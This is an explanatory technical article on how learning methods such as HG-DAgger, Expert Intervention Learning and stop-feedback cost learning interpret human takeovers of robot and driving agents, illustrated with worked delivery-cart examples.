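# What a human takeover says about the actions an AI agent took before it

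## What a takeover is and what its record contains

Learning from takeovers is a branch of machine learning in which a person, the *supervisor*, watches a system, the *agent*, and sometimes takes control of it, leaving a record from which the agent can learn to act better. The agent may be a robot arm, a driving policy or software that carries out tasks on a computer. A *takeover* happens when the supervisor takes control from the agent on their own initiative, and the actions they then perform are the *correction*. The record contains the moment of the takeover and everything the supervisor did afterwards. It does not contain the supervisor's reason, so anyone who designs a learning method has to assume one. The assumption built into a method is called a *reading* of the takeover.

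### States, actions, rewards and values

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn behaviour from rewards. A *state* describes the situation at one moment; for a delivery cart it might include position, speed and the distance to the nearest wall. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as steering left or braking. A *policy* is the rule that selects an action in each state, usually a neural network in current systems. After every action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a *reward*, a number used to grade that step.

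Reward is immediate, which makes it a poor guide by itself. A cart that heads for a wall at full speed may collect good rewards for a second or two before it crashes. Reinforcement learning therefore works with the *action value*, the total reward an agent can expect if it takes a given action now and follows its policy from then on. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write it in the standard form:

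$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(s_h,a_h)\right], \quad s_0=s,\ a_0=a$$

Here *s* is the state, *a* the action, π the policy, *R* the reward and *H* the number of steps remaining. E is the average over random outcomes. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. For example, if γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps from now adds 0.81 to the total.

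Ordinarily a designer writes the reward function in advance. A supervisor with a hand near the controls works from a private estimate of how well things will turn out after each possible action, and those estimates play the part of action values. The *value gap* of an action is how much worse it is than the best one available, in the supervisor's judgement:

$$\text{gap}(s,a) = \max_{a'} Q(s,a') - Q(s,a)$$

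The *takeover threshold* is the gap a supervisor tolerates before taking over.

### One supervised run

*Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a system in which a human supervisor can take over a simulated robot arm as it tries to put a pod into a coffee machine. At each time step, the agent observes the state, its policy selects a small movement, and the arm carries it out. The supervisor, who may be far away, watches a video stream in a web browser. A *silence* is a time step at which the supervisor could take over but does not.

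The task becomes difficult as the pod nears the slot, because only a narrow range of movements will get it in and any deviation drives it into the rim. A supervisor who expects the arm to fail holds down a button on a smartphone and moves the phone, and the arm follows. Once the arm is in a state from which the policy is likely to succeed, the supervisor hands control back to the agent. The researchers then add the run to their data, retrain the policy and repeat the process.

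Handing control of a physical robot to a person takes some engineering. Many robot policies now issue their actions in batches, so a queue of planned movements is still waiting when the person takes over. The system in *HELP* (2026), which lets people supervise many robots at once, deletes that queue and holds the robot in standby until the supervisor's virtual-reality controls are synchronised with the robot. A worker on the floor can also force a robot into takeover from a keyboard, while a remote operator steers. The person who objected to the agent's behaviour may therefore not be the person who corrected it, which matters for any method that treats the objection and the correction as one judgement.

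### What the log holds, and what it lacks

A good log records the action the agent proposed, the action the machine executed, who was in control, when the takeover happened, and how the run ended. In *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) ask for these and for each run to be clearly divided into autonomous, human-controlled and resumed segments. In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) study how to remove one person's influence from a robot that several people have corrected, so they also store which user made each correction and a copy of the policy before every update.

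During a correction, the machine carries out the supervisor's commands, so a log of executed actions alone omits what the agent proposed. To let people compare the agent's proposal with what the human did, the log has to record the proposal separately, even though it had no effect.

A single bit per time step records who was in control, 1 for the human and 0 for the agent. *I3L* (2026), a study of mobile robots that learn from corrections, derives its measures of human effort from such a marker. For example, the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 contains two takeovers, one for each run of ones. The human controlled 40% of the steps, and at ten steps a second the corrections lasted 0.4 seconds in total.

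A run that ends well after a takeover is not evidence that the agent was doing well before it. Gao and colleagues count such a run as assisted even when the agent performs the last stretch alone. A learning method that treats the final success as evidence for all the agent's actions will give its earlier mistakes some of the credit for the supervisor's correction. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes one remedy, TORL-VLA, a system in which success after a takeover does not count in favour of the actions the agent took before it.

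No field in this list records the reason for the takeover. A log may record a trigger, such as a button press, but an operator could press the button for almost any reason. Gao and colleagues describe a robot washing a cup, where the operator may step in to prevent a drop, to reposition the cup or to finish the wash. The lesson to draw is different in each case. They want logs to include the purpose of a correction as well, which somebody has to add.

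Researchers can ask operators why they took over. The study *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) had participants supervise a robot exploring an area and explain their decisions after each scenario. Novices tended to step in when the robot had plainly stopped or failed to progress. Experienced operators gave it more time and intervened when they detected inefficiency or failure. Some people also reacted to the surroundings, such as narrow passages and dead ends. Interventions made for any of these reasons would look the same in the log, and the explanations are recollections.

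The timestamp is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot over 24 runs. The agent's actions at the moments of takeover were about as good as its actions at other times, but the takeovers came after progress had stalled for a while. With eight participants this is a pilot result, but it gives reason to doubt that supervisors are always objecting to the last action before a takeover.

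The record also lacks what the agent would have done next. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that when a person edits a finished run, the original remains available for comparison. A takeover cuts the original short, so one can only estimate how it would have continued. The cart might have hit the wall or turned a moment later.

### Stops, ratings, nudges and requests for help

Several other signals resemble a takeover and might be confused with one in a carelessly kept log. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) treats switching a system off temporarily and steering it by hand as two levels of intervention, alike in that the automated system later resumes. They differ considerably for a learning method. In an *emergency stop*, the supervisor halts the agent without showing what to do instead, which leaves no correction to copy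 and no human action to compare with the agent's. Kaufmann and colleagues think stops are too infrequent and provide too little information to teach an agent its goals on their own, and would use them only alongside other feedback.

A person who rates an agent's behaviour knows that the grade is feedback, and the rating doesn't interrupt the behaviour. A takeover does interrupt it, and a supervisor who grabs a steering wheel may not intend to teach the agent anything. A missing rating may only mean that nobody asked for one, whereas if nobody takes over during a supervised run, someone who was supposed to be watching let the agent continue. How informative that is depends on how closely the supervisor was watching.

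Some takeovers begin when the robot asks for help. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to judge robot behaviour, divides interventions by whether the person or the robot decides when they happen. In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot decides. Within a budget of interventions, it calls for a human when a state is unfamiliar or likely to end in failure. The timing of such a handover depends on the robot's estimates and remaining budget, so it is not evidence that a supervisor disapproved of anything.

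Finally, a supervisor may push the agent's action in some direction without replacing it. Pathak and Krishna model this nudge as a blend:

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a^{\text{robot}} + \alpha\,a^{\text{exp}}$$

The symbol α is the strength of the correction, and *a*<sup>exp</sup> is the action the person would have preferred. At α = 0.3, the recorded action is 70% the robot's own, so treating it as the human's choice would wrongly attribute most of it to the human. In a full takeover, α = 1.

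### Copying the correction: HG-DAgger

An agent can learn from takeovers with hardly any interpretation of them. The standard example is HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), which Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) designed for autonomous driving. The simplest way to train a driving policy is behavioural cloning, in which the policy learns to reproduce recorded human driving. But small errors accumulate and carry the car into states that no human driver demonstrated. An earlier method, DAgger, addresses this by letting the half-trained policy drive and asking an expert for the right action in the states it reaches. At each step, a weighted coin toss determines whether the car executes the policy's action or the expert's. Kelly and colleagues objected that people drive badly under this arrangement because their commands seem to arrive late or have no effect, which lowers the quality of the training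 data.

In HG-DAgger the expert decides when to take control and keeps sole control until he or she hands it back. On the test car, turning the steering wheel started a takeover and pressing a button ended it. The method then collects its training data by a simple rule:

$$\mathcal{D}_i = \{(o_t,\ \pi_H(x_t)) \mid g(x_t)=1\}$$

At every step of round *i* when the human has control, the method stores the agent's observation *o* and the human's action π<sub>H</sub>(*x*). The gate *g* equals 1 when the state *x* lies outside the permitted set, which contains the states the expert considers safe. Neither the stored data nor the definition of the gate includes the agent's own action. The policy learns to imitate the corrections and the initial demonstrations, and the method includes no inference about what the agent was doing when the expert stepped in.

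Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with DAgger and behavioural cloning on a two-lane road with stationary cars on it. Each method started from 10,000 human-labelled steps and collected up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. On the real vehicle, with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and one road departure, and behavioural cloning had one collision and six departures. Kelly and colleagues caution that there was too little real-vehicle driving for these counts to carry much statistical weight, and that HG-DAgger does not suit tasks in which a human cannot spot danger and react quickly.

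HG-DAgger also uses takeovers to infer which states are risky, but not to judge the agent's earlier actions. Its policy is a group of neural networks, and the extent to which they disagree measures the policy's "doubt" about a state. The method logs the doubt at each takeover and averages the last quarter of these entries to set a risk threshold. In simulation, policies that started from states above the threshold collided about twelve times as often per metre as those that started below it.

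Mandlekar and colleagues criticised HG-DAgger for discarding the agent's own steps, because a policy retrained without them can change abruptly and make new mistakes. Their alternative trains on equal amounts of human and agent data. The new policy learns to imitate the agent's steps too, including those that led up to the takeover, so this method does not penalise those steps either.

### The cart at the corner

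Suppose an agent drives a delivery cart along a corridor and nears a corner where it has to turn left. It has four possible actions, which the supervisor values as follows.

| Action | Value to the supervisor | Value gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle left | 1.0 | 0 |
| Hard left | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Straight | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Braking | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The supervisor's takeover threshold is 0.5. The agent goes straight, and the supervisor sees a gap of 0.8, takes over and steers hard left. Hard left is not the best action available, but its gap is only 0.2, so the supervisor would not have taken over if the agent had chosen it. For simplicity, the example ignores reaction time, so the agent's action and the supervisor's belong to the same state. It also assumes that the supervisor applies the threshold exactly, whereas in probabilistic takeover models, a takeover becomes more likely as the gap grows.

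The log for this step records the proposed action (straight), the executed action (hard left), who was in control (the supervisor), the time and, later, the outcome. It does not include the table of values or the 0.5. HG-DAgger would store only the agent's observation at the corner with the label "hard left". That data would not show that gentle left was better, and it would include no rating of going straight.

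To learn something about going straight, a method needs one of three readings of the takeover. Under the *acceptability bound*, which underlies Expert Intervention Learning, going straight at this corner counts as unacceptable, and the state and action at each earlier step without a takeover count as acceptable. Under the *takeover penalty*, the takeover is itself a negative reward, and the agent learns to avoid takeovers. Under the *implied preference*, the takeover means that hard left was better than straight in this state.

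## The takeover as a verdict that the action was unacceptable

The acceptability bound underlies Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), a way of training robots that Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues introduced in 2020 in *Learning from Interventions*. Their longer version, *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021), adds proofs, an example in which copying corrections alone fails, and another experiment.

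In EIL's model, the supervisor considers some combinations of state and action "good enough", and these form a region *G*. While the agent stays in *G*, the supervisor doesn't intervene, even if they would have acted differently. As soon as the agent leaves *G*, the supervisor takes over and steers it back. At the cart's corner, gentle left and hard left are in *G*, but going straight and braking are outside it because their value gaps exceed 0.5.

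An agent that only has to avoid takeovers has less to learn than one that looks for the best action. It only needs to find the edge of *G* to stay inside it, whereas an agent that had to act optimally everywhere would have to ask the human about every state. Spencer and colleagues had driving and robot arms in mind, where there are often several adequate ways to do a task and the user does not much care which one the machine picks.

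### Three sets of data

After each run, EIL sorts the recorded steps into three sets. The *good set* contains the agent's steps up to some point before the takeover, or the whole run if nobody took over. The *bad set* contains the agent's last few steps before the takeover. The *correction set* contains every step the human controlled. The sets can overlap. A supervisor who takes over when the agent is in a bad state may need a moment to get out of it, so EIL can optionally add the first steps of the correction to the bad set as well.

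From these sets the agent learns a cost function *C*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*, *a*), where θ stands for the adjustable parameters. In each state, the agent picks the action with the lowest cost. Spencer and colleagues use the letter *Q* for this function, but it differs from the action values of the previous section. Lower is better, and the cost of an action need not equal the sum of anything that happens later. It only has to satisfy three constraints:

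$$\begin{aligned}
C_\theta(s,a) &\le B && \text{for steps in the good set}\\
C_\theta(s,a) &> B && \text{for steps in the bad set}\\
C_\theta(s,a) &< C_\theta(s,a') && \text{for steps in the correction set and every other action } a'
\end{aligned}$$

*B* is the cost threshold that separates acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. Its value is arbitrary, since adding the same amount to *B* and to every cost changes nothing, and the experiments set it to 0. The third constraint requires the human's action to have the lowest cost of any action in that state.

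Data from real supervisors will rarely satisfy all the constraints at once, so EIL penalises violations in proportion to their size. The penalties are *hinge losses*, which are zero when a constraint holds and rise in a straight line when it does not:

$$\begin{aligned}
\ell_{\text{good}} &= \max(0,\ C_\theta(s,a)-B)\\
\ell_{\text{bad}} &= \max(0,\ B-C_\theta(s,a))\\
\ell_{\text{corr}} &= \sum_{a'}\max(0,\ C_\theta(s,a)-C_\theta(s,a'))
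\end{aligned}$$

The first two make up the *bound loss*, which comes entirely from the timing of the takeover. The third, the *correction loss*, comes from what the human did afterwards. Training minimises the sum

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_{\text{bound}}] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_{\text{corr}}]$$

on all the data collected so far. The weight λ was 1 in the driving tests. With a very large λ only the correction loss matters, and EIL turns into a version of HG-DAgger.

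### What a takeover does to the cart's costs

Suppose that when the cart reaches the corner, its learned costs are −0.3 for going straight, −0.1 for a gentle left, 0.1 for a hard left and 0.4 for braking, and *B* is 0. Going straight has the lowest cost, so the cart goes straight, and the supervisor takes over and steers hard left.

Going straight belongs in the bad set, so its cost should be above 0. It is −0.3, which gives a bound loss of 0.3. Training can reduce this loss only by raising the cost of going straight, because the other three costs don't affect it.

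The correction loss compares hard left with each alternative.

| Alternative | Cost of hard left minus cost of alternative | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.1 − (−0.3) | 0.4 |
| Gentle left | 0.1 − (−0.1) | 0.2 |
| Braking | 0.1 − 0.4 | 0 |

The total is 0.6. To reduce it, training lowers the cost of hard left and raises the costs of straight and gentle left.

If each cost can move independently and training proceeds in steps of 0.1, the bound loss alone raises the cost of going straight until it reaches 0, then stops. Gentle left now has the lowest cost, at −0.1. It is also the action the supervisor prefers, but only by luck, because the verdict on going straight gives no information about the other three actions. If braking had started at −0.2, the cart would brake at this corner next time.

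With both losses, two steps are enough. Hard left ends at −0.1 and gentle left and straight end at 0, so the cart will steer hard left. But the supervisor prefers gentle left, so training has put the two left turns in the wrong order. This does little harm here because hard left is still acceptable. The verdict that going straight was unacceptable is correct. The mistake comes from the correction loss, which treats the human's action as the best one available.

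### How far back the verdict reaches

In their driving tests, Spencer and colleagues put the 15 steps ending at each takeover in the bad set. For a takeover at step 40, steps 1 to 25 count as good and steps 26 to 40 as bad. The bad set would contain only one step per takeover if supervisors took over as soon as the agent left *G*.

The number comes from the car's controller, which planned 15 steps ahead, or about 3 metres. When the car reached a bad state, it had typically been planning to go there for 15 steps, so the fault began when the bad state entered the plan. Spencer and colleagues also considered the expert's reaction time, but judged it much shorter than 15 steps. They put none of the human's own steps in the bad set, reasoning that a skilled expert recovers quickly.

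Some window of this kind is necessary because the agent compares the costs of actions only within a single state, so raising all of them equally doesn't change its behaviour. To keep the agent out of a bad state, the earlier action that led there must have a higher cost. Reinforcement learning carries value back from later states to earlier actions, but EIL doesn't, so the designer has to decide how many steps to blame.

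Any sound action inside the window is then labelled unacceptable too. If the cart had been going straight down the corridor for 14 steps before the corner, a 15-step window would include all of them, although going straight was right until the last step. Runs down the same corridor without a takeover would move the costs back towards acceptable. According to Spencer and colleagues, a badly chosen window gradually reduces EIL's performance to about the level of HG-DAgger.

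When a human takes over late, it is harder to choose how many of the preceding steps to label as bad. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) had human experts supervise simulated cars and tried EIL with windows of 5 and 30 steps. Labelling all 30 steps before a takeover as bad worked poorly, probably because many of them were fine. Labelling every step outside the bad window as good also worked poorly, so they added a buffer and counted a step as good only if it lay outside the 30 steps before a takeover.

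### A guarantee from yes/no feedback

Spencer and colleagues prove that the bound loss can work without any corrections. In each of *N* rounds the agent runs its current policy, receives a good or bad label for its steps, and retrains on all the labels so far. At least one of the *N* policies then satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\ell_{\text{bound}}] \le \varepsilon_N + \gamma_N$$

Here ε<sub>N</sub> is the average loss over all *N* rounds of the single best parameter setting, chosen in hindsight. The *regret* γ<sub>N</sub> is how much the agent's average loss exceeds ε<sub>N</sub>. The bound holds because the best of the *N* policies does no worse than their average, which is at most the two terms on the right. Retraining on all past data makes the regret shrink at a rate of roughly 1/*N* if the losses are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed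 amount. A plain hinge loss is not strongly convex, so this rate requires an added penalty on large parameters.

The left side measures the loss in the states that the policy itself reaches. This is the advantage DAgger has over behavioural cloning, and here the agent gets it from only a yes or no at each step, which an emergency stop could provide.

The guarantee has limits that help reconcile it with the view of Kaufmann and colleagues that stops should only supplement other feedback. It bounds violations of the labels, so it doesn't protect against errors in the labels themselves. ε<sub>N</sub> is small only if some setting of the parameters can separate the good steps from the bad. The proof needs losses that are convex in the parameters, which holds for the simple weighted sum of features in the driving tests but not for a neural network. An agent can also avoid bad steps without completing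 its task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows this for supervisors who object to only a few things.

### Why copying recoveries does not teach avoidance

A similar result holds for minimising the correction loss alone, which is roughly what HG-DAgger does. The agent can imitate the human's recoveries nearly as well as its policy class allows and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the situations that require them.

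The counterexample has two junctions. At the first, the agent goes left or right. If it goes left, it arrives at the second junction, where the expert always takes over and turns left. An agent that has learned to turn left at both junctions copies the expert perfectly, so its correction loss is 0, but the expert has to take over on every run. An agent that goes right at the first junction never needs the expert, and its correction loss is also 0. The bound loss does distinguish the two agents, since it is 2 for the first and 0 for the second.

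The example proves that imitating recoveries does not guarantee that an agent will learn to avoid the situations that require them. It does not prove that imitation usually fails to teach this. The example also leaves out the initial demonstrations that HG-DAgger learns from, which can teach an agent to go right at the first junction.

### The test on a physical car

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car that had to learn a sharp right turn. At every step, the car chose from 64 short planned paths, scoring each on four features: whether it crossed a boundary, how sharply it curved, how close it came to an obstacle and how far it strayed from a reference route. The reference route could cut through obstacles, so the car could not follow it exactly. A human expert, told to be as consistent as possible, took over to prevent collisions and jerky steering.

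Each method started with the same very poor settings and one example drive, then had 24 rounds of 70 steps. The sample counts below are the number of samples needed to reach a policy that consistently avoided collisions. Jerkiness measures how fast the steering angle changes.

| Driver | Expert samples | Total samples | Jerkiness | Mean distance to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
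| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| Behavioural cloning | over 1,680 | over 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
| Human | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

HG-DAgger stopped colliding after half as much driving as EIL and with fewer expert samples. It also kept slightly further from obstacles. But EIL drove more smoothly, with jerkiness 38% lower than HG-DAgger's and close to the human's. Behavioural cloning was smoother still but never learned to avoid collisions.

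In simulation, EIL needed the fewest expert samples and the least driving overall. The physical test doesn't support that finding, but it does support the idea that HG-DAgger learns undesirable behavior from its data. HG-DAgger trains mostly on recoveries, which are abrupt, and the car it controlled weaved. EIL also learned from the smooth stretches where the expert didn't intervene.

It is harder to tell whether the verdicts themselves made the difference. The test did not include the method of Mandlekar and colleagues, which also keeps the agent's steps, without judging them, and might have produced smooth driving too. The test also covered only one corner, and the results include no measure of how much they would vary between repetitions.

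### Silence as approval

Of the 1,120 samples EIL needed on the physical car, 809 were the agent's own steps. EIL labeled these steps using only the timing of takeovers, and it labeled most of them as approved because the human had not taken over. If the absence of a takeover is a poor sign of approval, EIL learns from many wrong labels.

People are known to rate agents irregularly. *DQN-TAMER* (2018), a method for learning from human ratings, allows for raters who often fail to respond when the agent does something right, and for raters who leave before training ends. A missing rating is only missing data, but EIL treats a missing takeover as approval, so a run that nobody watched looks the same as one the supervisor approved of throughout.

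A small calculation shows when this matters. Suppose a share *u* of the agent's actions is unacceptable, the supervisor misses a share *m* of those, and never takes over without cause. Then

$$P(\text{unacceptable} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{u\,m}{u\,m + 1 - u}$$

If 10% of the actions are unacceptable and the supervisor misses 30% of them, about 3% of the approvals are wrong. With the same miss rate, that share rises to 23% if half the actions are unacceptable. So inattention causes the highest rate of wrong approvals early in training, when the agent performs poorly. Zhu and colleagues expect this to be partly offset because people watch a poor agent closely and relax once they begin to trust it.

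Their experiments measured the harm from late takeovers. In one, a car had to travel as far as it could along a four-lane highway without crashing. EIL's car covered 130 units of distance on average and ended every run in a crash or off the road. HG-DAgger, which does not treat the absence of a takeover as approval, covered 510 and ended 85% of its runs that way. Zhu and colleagues think late takeovers caused EIL's poor results, because dangerous steps kept good labels and made the learned costs too optimistic. On a roundabout, however, EIL completed the task as often as HG-DAgger (61% of runs) and ended fewer runs early (30% against 36%). The highway data contained over 2,200 takeovers, more than any of the other experiments, so more mislabelled steps could accumulate there.

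Delay also harms methods that only copy corrections. Zhu and colleagues trained HG-DAgger on a simulated humanoid with three data sets of equal size, using a programmed expert whose delay they could control. The policy earned a reward of 4,165 when takeovers were prompt, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long ones. An expert who waits until a crash is imminent demonstrates how to avoid the crash, but not how to avoid the situation that led to it.

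Even an attentive supervisor can leave a bad action unchallenged. Pronovost and colleagues point out that an action with no chance of a takeover can still lead to states in which one is unavoidable. A cart, for example, might speed along an empty corridor without objection and then reach the corner too fast to turn. The absence of a takeover indicates approval only if the supervisor is attentive and foresees where each action leads.

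### Whether the action was at fault

EIL can also penalize the best action available. Suppose the speeding cart is going so fast that every action at the corner ends in a scrape against the wall, and it chooses gentle left, the least bad of them. The supervisor takes over anyway. The mistake was failing to slow down several steps earlier, but EIL puts gentle left in the bad set and lowers its rating, which may lead the cart to choose a worse action next time.

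EIL can represent a situation like this. If the costs of all four actions are above *B*, the state itself is bad, but gentle left can still have the lowest cost. The verdict shows only that the cost of the agent's action is above *B*. Evidence about the other three actions has to come from the correction, from other runs, or from features that carry the cost over to similar actions. If the supervisor also steers gently left, the correction loss makes gentle left the lowest-cost action again.

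When supervisors take over because progress has stalled, as in the pilot study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, treating the takeover as a verdict on the last action is usually wrong. A longer window of actions is more likely to include the real mistake, but it also includes more actions that were acceptable. The problem was milder in the driving tests because each action was a planned path about 3 metres long, and the car scored it on the states along the way, so a bad state within those 3 metres counted against the action that led to it.

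### Costs learned from stops

Safe reinforcement learning has its own use for such verdicts. In that field an agent has a cost function, which measures danger, as well as a reward. It looks for the policy with the highest reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a limit:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le c_{\max}$$

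EIL's *B* applies to each step separately, whereas *c*<sub>max</sub> applies to the total cost over a run, so a policy can include a few risky steps if the rest are safe. The agent can also learn from the reward what to do within the limit, which it cannot learn from a verdict. But somebody has to write the cost function, and few people could list everything a car should not do, so several methods learn the function from human feedback.

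Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, learn it from emergency stops. They assume that the probability of a stop depends on how much danger lies ahead:

$$P(\text{stop} \mid s,\pi) = 1-\exp\left(-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\ \Big|\ s_0=s,\ \pi\right]\right)$$

The parameters α and γ describe how cautious the supervisor is. Suppose the cart is five steps from a wall, the penalty for hitting it is 1, and α is 1. A supervisor with γ = 0.8 discounts that penalty to 0.33 and stops the cart with 28% probability. A more far-sighted supervisor, with γ = 0.98, discounts it to 0.90 and stops the cart with 59% probability.

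In this model, a stop reflects the current state and what the supervisor believes the policy will do next, rather than a judgment of the last action. The supervisor would stop the speeding cart well before the corner, and the learner would not have to treat the action at that moment as the mistake.

The learner keeps one data set of states in which it was stopped and another of states from runs without a stop. It then estimates which cost function would make this pattern of stops likely. The absence of a stop is evidence that a state is less dangerous, but how strong that evidence is depends on how cautious the supervisor is assumed to be, so a single case without a stop does not prove that a state is safe. Poletti and colleagues subtract the estimated cost from the reward instead of imposing a limit.

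The method was tested on a simulated agent that had to reach a goal among five hazards. A program issued the stops according to the formula. After 100 rounds of feedback, the agent earned about five times as much reward as the best agent trained without it.

To test the formula, Poletti and colleagues asked 100 volunteers to watch videos of the agent and say whether and when they would stop it. In three of the four videos with reported timings, the median answer was close to a time the model produced. The comparison is lenient, because the model had several settings of γ for each video and only one had to come close. The volunteers were also watching recordings, with nothing at stake.

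*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a stop as a preference for halting over continuing along the same path, so a stop provides information only about things on that path. With unlimited feedback from an ideal teacher, stops left more uncertainty about the reward than demonstrations, corrections or comparisons between runs. With limited feedback, the order can change. In a grid world with lava, stops did better than comparisons of randomly chosen runs because the stops clustered at the edge of the lava, which the agent most needed to learn about.

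### Costs learned from safe and unsafe labels

A supervisor can also review a run afterwards and mark stretches of it as safe or unsafe. The supervisor's reaction time then no longer affects the labels, and an unmarked stretch no longer counts as approval. But each label covers many steps, so it is still unclear which of them made a stretch unsafe.

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, use a strict rule: a segment is unsafe if it contains even one unsafe step. The probability that a segment is safe is then the product of the probabilities for its steps, and over long segments this product collapses. If each of 500 steps is safe with a probability of 99%, the whole segment is safe with a probability of only 0.7%. Products this small make training unstable, so Chirra and colleagues give every step the label of its segment. The estimate for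 a step then becomes a simple ratio:

$$p_{\text{safe}}(s,a)=\frac{d_{\text{safe}}(s,a)}{d_{\text{safe}}(s,a)+d_{\text{unsafe}}(s,a)}$$

The two quantities *d* measure how often the step occurs in safe and in unsafe segments. If the ratio of safe occurrences to all occurrences is below one half, the step gets a cost of 1, and otherwise 0. Suppose the cart's log has 40 instances of driving straight down the corridor, 25 of them in segments that later went wrong at the corner. The ratio is 15/40, so driving straight down the corridor counts as unsafe.

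With enough feedback, the method may still mistake a safe step for an unsafe one, but not the reverse, because an unsafe step never occurs in a safe segment. A policy that keeps the learned cost within the limit therefore also keeps the true cost within it, though the policy may be needlessly cautious. Shorter segments reduce this problem, but only one-step segments are sure to remove it.

Chirra and colleagues compared their agents with the best run of an agent that knew the true cost. In 7 of 11 simulated tasks, their agents reached roughly 80% or more of its performance. But in the tasks with small obstacles, they had to use labels for single steps, which take a lot of human effort to collect. A script supplied all the labels, so the results do not show how well the method works when people make labelling errors. A learned cost function can also be reused to train a different agent. Chirra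 and colleagues used one learned with a simple point-shaped robot to train a four-legged robot. On one task, the four-legged robot broke the safety rule in 0.18% of steps, compared with 0.63% for a robot trained with the true cost, but it earned less reward.

This method needs to know the limit *c*<sub>max</sub> in advance. *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) learns from labelled runs with both the cost and the limit unknown. The two are hard to separate, since adding the same amount to the limit and to the total cost leaves every label unchanged, much as with EIL's *B*. *TRACES* therefore estimates the probability that the run is safe so far, and scores each step by the factor by which it changes that probability. If the estimate goes from 0.98 to 0.96 to 0.24, the second step scores 0.98 and gets almost none of the blame, while the third scores 0.25 and gets most of it.

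This draws finer distinctions than a fixed window, but it assumes that a run can never become safer as it goes on. That assumption is reasonable for collisions, but it fits less well when a supervisor grows uneasy as the cart drifts towards a wall and relaxes when it straightens out.

Zhu and colleagues return to actual takeovers and also ask the expert to rate how late each one was, from 1 (a minor mistake) to 4 (a crash that the expert could not prevent). They assume that the expert takes over when the cost accumulated over the last 30 steps exceeds a threshold, and that a later takeover means a higher threshold. A stretch that led to a takeover must therefore have a higher cost than any stretch in which an expert with the same or a lower threshold did not take over. The method learns costs from these comparisons, so it does not need to label steps without a takeover as good or every step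 before a takeover as bad.

On the highway, the method's car travelled 928 units and ended 34% of its runs early, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the experts' own grades with the delay they had asked the experts to aim for, the share of runs that ended early rose to 58%. The comparisons were not enough by themselves, because 99% of runs ended early without the examples that the full method adds by distorting the expert's actions. Each of these examples has a cost equal to the size of the distortion.

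## The takeover as a negative reward

EIL leaves its designer to decide how many steps before a takeover to blame. Under the takeover penalty, the designer can usually skip that decision. The step before a takeover earns a reward of −1, every other step earns 0, and ordinary reinforcement learning works out which earlier actions made the takeover likely. If there is no other reward, the value of an action is a forecast of takeovers:

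$$Q_\pi(s,a) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t k_t\right], \quad s_0=s,\ a_0=a$$

Here *k*<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the supervisor takes over straight after step *t*, and 0 otherwise. Actions that no takeover ever follows have the highest possible value, 0.

### How the penalty reaches earlier actions

*Q-learning*, a standard way to estimate action values, corrects its estimate after every step:

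$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The learning rate η sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence, which is the reward *r* plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state *s*′. The discounted value carries penalties back to earlier actions.

When the cart speeds down the corridor, it reaches the corner too fast, and the supervisor takes over no matter which action it takes there. After enough runs, all four actions at the corner have a value of about −1. If γ is 0.9, speeding has a value of −0.9 one step before the corner and −0.81 two steps before it. Slowing down at that point lets the cart handle the corner, so the value of slowing down stays at 0. The cart therefore learns to slow down in the corridor, even though the supervisor never took over there.

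The penalty does not travel back if the agent has a way out. When the cart arrives at a sensible speed and goes straight, only going straight loses value. The best action at the corner is still worth 0, so driving down the corridor keeps its value too. EIL's 15-step window would have put those corridor steps in the bad set. (Some methods average over the actions the agent actually takes instead of using the best one. They pass back part of the penalty for as long as the agent sometimes goes straight.)

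Silence also matters less than in EIL. A step without a takeover earns 0, and its value still falls if takeovers tend to follow it. But 0 is the highest reward available, so if a supervisor looks away whenever the cart speeds, speeding ends up with the highest value an action can have.

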